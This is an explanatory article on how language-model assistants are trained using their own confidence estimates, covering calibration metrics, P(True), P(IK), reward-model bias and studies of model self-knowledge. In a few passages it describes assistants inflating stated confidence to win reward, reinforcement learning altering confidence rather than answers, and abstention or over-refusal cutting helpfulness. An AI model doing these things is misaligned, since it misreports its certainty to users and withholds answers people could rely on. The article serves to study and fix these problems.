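# Training language-model assistants with their own self-evaluations

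## Calibration, honesty and helpfulness in assistant training

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws from those probabilities, one token at a time, to produce a reply. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

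The same model can also estimate how good its own output is, including how likely an answer is to be right, whether it knows the answer, and whether a reply followed the instructions. These estimates are *self-evaluation signals*. Researchers feed them back into training, mostly hoping to produce an assistant that makes fewer false statements, or at least flags the answers it is likely to get wrong. This training can make the assistant less useful, because a model can also reduce its mistakes by answering fewer questions or answering more vaguely. Evaluating a method therefore means checking both whether the model became more truthful or better calibrated and what it lost in accuracy, detail or willingness to answer.

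### From pretrained model to assistant

Training starts with a huge body of text. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The resulting *pretrained* or *base* model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Developers fix this in post-training. The openly documented recipes for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, use supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

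Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token training as pretraining, but on a much smaller and better-chosen set of prompts paired with good responses. The model learns the format of a helpful reply by imitating these responses.

The next stage uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better. The label can come from a person, another model, or a rule of thumb. In 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the answer labeled as better came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the other from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

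The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a *reward model* $R$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number. Its training loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Then the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the assistant's probabilities towards answers that score well.

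Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces $R$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This quantity measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. Training therefore directly raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. A DPO-trained model still contains an implicit reward model, since anyone can compute this quantity for a new answer and use it as a score.

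Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule that usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR is therefore limited to tasks with checkable results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which follows the Tülu 3 recipe, uses two sets of maths problems and a set of instructions for which a program can check compliance.

A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as sampling a group of answers to each question and judging each answer by its reward relative to the others in the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model writes eight answers to one maths problem, two of them correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Most versions then divide these differences by the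 spread of the rewards. The algorithm makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A reply of "I don't know" normally earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### Truthful, calibrated, honest, helpful

*Truthfulness* is whether a statement matches the world. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true no matter who writes it or how confident they are.

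*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it only makes sense over many answers. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence.

For comparing training methods, it is useful to define *honesty* narrowly, as agreement between what a model writes and what it believes. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from token probabilities or repeated samples, which can disagree. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If its internal probabilities overwhelmingly favour Sydney and it writes "Sydney, I'm almost sure", it is honest but wrong. If it writes "certainly Canberra" when half of its sampled answers are Sydney, the answer is correct but misrepresents the model's confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses this narrow definition and asks models to express their internal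 confidence whether or not the answer is right, a goal usually called faithful calibration.

Researchers use the term "honesty" in different ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and more. Grouping these properties is a problem because training can improve one while worsening another. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, GPT-4 did much better after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick the truth over an appealing falsehood, but its calibration on a different test got clearly worse.

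None of these properties guarantees a useful assistant. A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, but it doesn't help anyone. *Helpfulness* therefore has to be assessed separately, and it has no single measure. The simplest is accuracy over all the questions asked. The share of questions answered reveals *abstention* (declining to answer), including *over-refusal* (declining questions that the model would have got right). Detail matters for longer texts, since a biography with twenty correct facts is more helpful than one with five. Another measure is human preference. OpenAI had people compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's responses to 5,214 real prompts, in random order and without saying which model wrote which, and the labelers preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts. Preference captures things that accuracy misses, but it is also affected by tone, including a confident tone,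 so preference alone is a poor way to evaluate a method meant to teach a model to admit doubt.

### Scoring confidence

Every standard metric of confidence needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer is right. In a hypothetical set of ten answers, a model gives 90% confidence to five, four of which are right, and 60% confidence to the other five, two of which are right. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

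*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.4 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

The *Brier score* is the average, over individual answers rather than groups, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one at 90% contributes 0.81, the two right ones at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones at 60% contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, more than a third of which comes from the one wrong answer at 90%, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

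*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

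Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The model in the middle row always states its average accuracy as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always gives 70%, and warn that ECE can approach zero for this reason alone. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot distinguish the overconfident first row from the corrected third row, and only the Brier score distinguishes all three.

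The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model gives confidence $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is fixed once the model has chosen its answer, and the first is smallest at $q = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.33 at 90%. This makes the Brier score a natural candidate for a training reward as well as an evaluation metric.

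ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable, because they depend on how the researchers group the answers. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each of ten groups, while many others divide the confidence scale into ten equal intervals.

### Four readings of one model's confidence

The metrics take a confidence score as given. Getting one out of a model is less straightforward, and researchers have four main ways.

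They can read the *token probability*, the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of one letter. For longer answers, the probabilities have to be averaged over the words, because otherwise length alone would lower the result.

Researchers can compute *P(True)* by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true or false, and taking the probability it assigns to "true". A related measure, *P(IK)*, for "I know", is the model's probability of answering correctly before any answer has been proposed. Researchers can also ask for a *stated confidence*, which the model writes as a number or in words. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), includes the model's own response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. A third method is to ask the same question many times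 and measure *sample agreement*. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), 6 of 10 samples give the most common answer, so the confidence is 0.6. The paper uses such scores as training targets for stated confidence. Sample agreement takes many times the computation, and the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

These four measures of confidence are not interchangeable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets. It held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when its token probability was read. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that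 of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so the change of context alone could determine which signal looked better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six chat models the same answers twice, once as the assistant's own reply and once as part of the user's message. P(True) was about 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the confidence the models stated in words was about 27 points higher. This is especially a problem for self-evaluation, where a model has to judge its own answers.

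A self-evaluation signal can enter training at several points. Researchers can use it to change the training data, for instance by relabelling a question with "I don't know" wherever the model's samples contradict each other. They can use it to rank answers, which produces preference pairs without human judges. They can make it part of the reward in reinforcement learning, or train the model to produce a separate report on its answer, with its own reward. The choice affects how easily training can go wrong. When researchers compute the signal once from a frozen model and use it to build a dataset, the model can't alter the signal later in that round of training. When the signal is part of the reward, reinforcement learning will tend to change the model's confidence instead of its answers if doing so raises the reward.

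### Why preference training makes models overconfident

Pretraining encourages calibration, though this isn't its purpose. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is also a proper scoring rule. If a context leads to one continuation 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a model minimizes its loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

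Reinforcement learning has no such property. If the first continuation earns more reward on average, a model maximises reward by producing it every time. Developers usually add a penalty for diverging from the starting model, which weakens this effect, but training still tends to concentrate probability on the continuation with the higher reward.

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is a pair of plots in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and read the model's probability for each of the options A to D. It grouped these probabilities by size and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. For the pretrained model, the points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. After post-training they no longer did, and OpenAI described the damage to calibration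 as significant. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the report gives no sign that the model had become less capable. The plots cover one model from 2023 and one kind of confidence, the token probability of a letter. Few similar plots have been published since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

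Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of six open Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. With identical prompts, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format, as ordinary users do, added another 2.7 points of ECE. For the small Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, while ECE rose from 4% to 24%.

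Concentrated probabilities explain overconfidence in the token probabilities, but they don't obviously explain why an assistant *writes* "Confidence: 9" after a wrong answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looks for an explanation in the reward model.

Researchers first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering each of a set of commonsense questions. Models that had only had supervised fine-tuning gave scores across the scale, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO gave mostly scores near the top. The researchers then took RewardBench, a standard set of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models, and appended a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In the cleanest version of the test, the two answers being compared differed only in that number. The reward models consistently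 scored the copy with higher confidence above the other, for both chosen and rejected answers. A DPO-trained model, used as an implicit reward model, had the same bias. When the researchers put high confidence on the rejected answer and low confidence on the chosen one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

So an assistant in RLHF can get more reward by stating a higher confidence score, whatever the answer. The reason reward models score this way is less certain. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so training would not have taught the reward model that high confidence on a bad answer is worse than low confidence. A general preference for confident prose in the data would then be enough to make the reward model favor higher scores.

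Newer reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. Subtracting a single direction from the models' internal activations reduced the bias in all five without lowering their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which suggests that much of the bias is a fairly superficial reaction to hedging words.

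It is harder to tell how much the bias harms calibration in the finished assistant, because Leng and colleagues' results are mixed. They conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but it lowers ECE in several of their comparisons. On grade-school maths with written-out reasoning, PPO lowered a Llama 3 model's ECE from 0.44 to 0.26, but a rise in accuracy from 55% to 74% accounts for the whole drop. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and on that assumption the average confidence was about 0.985 before PPO and 0.996 after. The model wrote "10" nearly every time, and "10" was wrong less often after PPO because the model had got better at maths. AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, so the stated confidence carried almost no information at either point.

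Leng and colleagues also tried two fixes. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it favours high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other keeps the reward model unchanged and scores each answer with its confidence removed. High confidence then raises the reward if that score is above a running average and lowers it if the score is below. Both fixes generally lowered ECE with little or no loss of accuracy. On the commonsense questions, with direct answers, the second fix brought the Llama 3 model's ECE down to 0.05, from 0.17 under ordinary PPO. Accuracy was about 77%, compared with 76% under PPO.

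AUROC, though, was 0.58 under both. This closely resembles the middle row of the table above, where confidence falls to roughly the right level but is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A version of the first repair for DPO did raise a Mistral model's AUROC on the maths problems, from 0.53 to 0.72. Still, a fall in ECE is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless AUROC or the Brier score also improves.

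Removing the learned reward model doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no reward model to exploit, but in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding correctness alone left models more overconfident than any of the alternatives did.

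## Anthropic's 2022 tests of whether models know what they know

A self-evaluation signal is worth training on only if it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published a long series of experiments testing whether it does. They introduced P(True) and P(IK) and hoped to lay the groundwork for training more honest models.

The researchers used four Anthropic models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Except in one quick experiment, the models had been pretrained but not trained as assistants, so the researchers had to steer them with the prompt, often by putting solved examples before the question. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt with 20 examples is a 20-shot prompt.

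### Calibration on lettered answers

The first experiments use multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gives a question ("Who was the first president of the United States?"), lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), and ends with "Answer:". The researchers read the probability the model assigns to each letter.

Calibration was better when the model answered with an option's letter than when it had to rewrite the whole option. If the model has to write the answer out, it can split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so that none of these gets a high probability even if the model strongly favours Washington. With letters, each option is a single token and the model sees all the options before choosing.

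When answer options were lettered, the largest models' probabilities closely matched the frequency of right answers on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with few-shot prompting. It was also good on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for the models. A model can be well calibrated on a task it is bad at, and the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

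However, a model can do well on this test by identifying the best option without knowing whether that option is right. To separate these two abilities, the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy dropped a lot and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option, and showing it 5 or 20 solved examples did not remove the bias.

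Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The researchers took the correct option and a random wrong one from each BIG Bench question, and asked the model whether each option was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this test, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

The quick experiment on an assistant concerned one that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Its letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, as GPT-4's later did. The researchers then adjusted the *temperature* $T$, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1:

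$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. If the assistant gives 97% to one of two options and 3% to the other, $T = 2.5$ changes these to about 80% and 20%. That temperature largely fixed the model's calibration on three different tests. It doesn't affect accuracy, because the option with the highest probability stays on top. RLHF seems to have exaggerated this model's preferences without scrambling their order. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

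Later work supports the contrast between pretrained and preference-trained models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model, measuring confidence by how much sampled answers agreed in meaning. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. On this measure, though, size hardly mattered for pretrained models, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The improvement with size that Anthropic found may therefore come partly from larger models handling the lettered format better.

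### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so the model has to propose an answer before it can judge one. The researchers therefore use two separate prompts to measure P(True). They first ask the model a question, such as who the third US president was, and sample an answer at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Suppose it writes "James Monroe". They then show it the question again with "James Monroe" as the proposed answer and ask whether this is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

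Models find it harder to judge their own answers than options written by people, since a model's wrong answers are usually ones it finds plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were sampled from smaller models. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. On arithmetic, the largest model gave nearly all of its answers a P(True) above 50%, although its right answers still tended to score higher than its wrong ones. Adding 20 solved examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

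Showing the model more of its own samples also helped. The researchers drew five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether one of them was right. In the paper's example, the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". The list gives the model alternatives to compare. It also shows that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once, so this version of P(True) can draw on agreement among the samples.

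The researchers tested P(True) on five kinds of task:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage
- arithmetic problems
- GSM8K, grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing
- HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions and a program tests them

The extra samples clearly improved self-evaluation on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, which have short answers. They helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval. One likely reason is that correct solutions to these tasks can look different from one another. In an appendix, the researchers drew 200 answers per question and measured how varied they were. On TriviaQA, low variety was a sign that the model knew the answer. On HumanEval, it became a less reliable sign as the models grew, because the larger ones wrote many different programs that all worked.

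The practical test was to keep only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were substantially more accurate than the full set of answers, and the gap widened with model size. As models grew, they thus improved faster at checking answers than at producing them. The paper shows these gains only in charts, without exact figures.

Filtering like this doesn't add to the model's knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and the filter keeps 60 answers, 45 of them right. Accuracy among the kept answers is 75%, but the user gets 45 right answers instead of 50 and no answer to 40 questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

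Brier scores on the harder tasks can also be misleading. The smallest models got nearly every HumanEval problem wrong, so they could get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

P(True) has since had mixed results on newer assistants. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) measured it on paragraph-length answers to MMLU questions, without solved examples. Qwen3-32B did well, with an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.861. Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.200 and an AUROC of 0.584, so its P(True) barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's good results came from pretrained models with examples in the prompt, and a developer can't assume they hold for a particular assistant. Researchers have still used P(True) in training, for example to rank factual claims.

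### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK) applies to the question as a whole, before any answer exists. Anthropic's pretrained models had no built-in way to output it, so the researchers trained them to.

They made the training labels by sampling. For each TriviaQA question, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1, and the researchers checked each against the known answer. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". Contradictory labels may look like a mistake, but they teach the model a probability. If $k$ of the 30 answers are right, the training loss for the question is

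$$-k \log p - (30-k)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's P(IK). The loss is smallest at $p = k/30$, so the best response to 20 right answers out of 30 is a P(IK) of about 67%.

The prediction comes from a *classification head*, a small extra output that turns the model's internal state into one number. The researchers trained the head and the whole model together, and read the number at the last token of the question. They also tried having the model write a percentage, but kept the head because early experiments showed no major gains.

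These labels measure the model's chance of answering correctly, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, an AI researcher, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks a number at random, it will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75%.

On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The harder test was whether a model trained only on trivia could predict its success on other kinds of task. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four kinds of task together. These scores count the model as knowing an answer if more than half of its sampled answers are right.

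| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

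After training only on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic problems by its chance of solving them more accurately than it ranked trivia questions by its chance of answering them. But its Brier score on arithmetic was poor because the probabilities it gave didn't match how often it was right. On Lambada, it gave low probabilities to everything and got a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always saying 50%. P(IK) was mostly too low on new tasks.

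Training on four tasks helped on every task tested, including GSM8K, which neither model had trained on. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, although the errors switched from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model failed most of these problems, so low confidence estimates were nearly always right.

Later work on open models found a similar pattern. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations without changing the model. The activations were recorded after the question but before any answer. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on quite different sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. The probes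 did less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether giving the model a relevant article changed its P(IK). The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Articles raised P(IK) across TriviaQA, and shorter ones raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The training questions had come without articles, so the model can't have learned from the labels how an article should affect P(IK).

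Hints on GSM8K problems had a similar effect. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution. They also tried misleading hints, made from the model's own reasoning on attempts that reached a wrong answer. These still raised P(IK), though less than good hints did. Hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A high AUROC for P(IK) doesn't prove that the model has any self-knowledge, because a classifier could do well just by recognizing hard questions, such as obscure trivia that most models will miss.

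To check whether P(IK), a model's predicted probability of answering correctly, reflects more than question difficulty, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One had seen four copies of a high-quality dataset, while the other had seen one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 test questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B averaged 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it got right, so P(IK) can't reflect question difficulty alone, but the differences are small.

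Even this difference could have come from the labels. Model A had trained on its own results, and another model could have learned the same things from them, such as that A is good at sport and bad at opera. So the researchers trained both models on A's results and, separately, both on B's results. If a model has inside access to what it knows, it should predict its own results better than the other model does after the same training.

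| Starting model | AUROC for predicting A | AUROC for predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B had an advantage in predicting itself, while model A had none. Kadavath and colleagues call this mixed but encouraging.

Tests on larger models haven't strengthened the case. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. When they trained each model to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see Llama's answer, Qwen did better, apparently because it knew more of the right answers. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict correctness using results from eight models, including its own. It predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835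 when trained only on its own results. Training on all eight models' results gave it much more data, but most of it was about other models.

A test like this can miss self-knowledge if the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, because whatever predicts one model's success will then largely predict the other's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized open models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. They trained probes on each model's activations to predict a given model's correctness. Over all questions, probes on a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over probes on the other model's.

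On factual questions where the models differed, however, the model's own activations did better. The advantage was modest, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in a version of the test that also included a larger Qwen model as an outside predictor. There was no advantage for maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on the problem itself.

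P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for language models in general, plus a little about the particular model. This is good enough for many uses, since an assistant that declines questions because models tend to get them wrong will still avoid many mistakes. Refusal training also relies on labels much like Anthropic's. The difference between general difficulty and what a particular model knows matters more when that model is unusual, for example because it has learned a subject that most others haven't.

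### Predicting behaviour is easier than predicting correctness

The strongest evidence that models can have inside access to themselves comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour, correct or not. Typically, they gave a model a prompt such as "What's the next animal? sheep, lion, cow" and asked what the second character of its answer would be. The model had to reply immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see what the model actually wrote.

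Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. On kinds of prompts that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

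The self-trained models were also better calibrated about their own behaviour. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% probability to "a" as the second character. On the animal prompts, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o predicting Llama and 23.0 for Llama before training. Llama achieved this even though its training examples showed only its most likely answer, not how likely that answer was. These figures are for one property on one set of prompts. Llama's advantage was also clear for predicting the first word of its answer, but not for two other properties.

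Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. That would explain why the method failed for longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write, and why good self-prediction needn't help with honesty about facts. A model can predict that it would name Sydney as Australia's capital just by working out its own answer, but to predict that this answer would be wrong, it would need knowledge about Australia that it evidently lacks.

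The results fit this distinction. In their early experiments, Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if their own answers would be correct ("knows what it knows"), and most models couldn't beat always guessing the most common result. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to make counterfactual predictions about their own behaviour and each other's, and also found no advantage in self-prediction.

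### Accuracy or consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions about general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), each model gave its confidence before answering.

Multiple choice lets the researchers calculate two quantities exactly. *Accuracy* on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. *Output consistency* is how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

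$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if all the probability is on one option.

If a model answering a four-option question about the capital of Australia puts 97% on Canberra and 1% on each of the other cities, its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is about 0.88. If it puts the 97% on Sydney instead, its accuracy falls to 0.01, but its consistency is still about 0.88. If it gives each city 25%, its accuracy is 0.25 and its consistency is 0.

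Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. These percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then trained a linear probe, along with a small set of add-on weights in the model, to predict accuracy, and the correlation on held-out topics rose to 0.73. They had no untrained probe for comparison, so part of the increase may come from reading a probe instead of a written number. The training produced a separate confidence predictor rather than a more truthful model, because the models could no longer answer questions with the add-on weights active.

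How closely the predictor's confidence tracked accuracy, rather than consistency, depended on how similar the test was to its training. The arithmetic models were trained on eight categories of problem and tested on a ninth, easy multiplication, which is very similar to the others. For one Qwen model, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The medical test used whole subjects left out of the training, such as ophthalmology. On that test, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was highly confident on many questions it almost always got wrong, because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

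When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and general subjects, the models' confidence also followed consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. In medicine and general subjects, it still followed accuracy mostly on the training questions.

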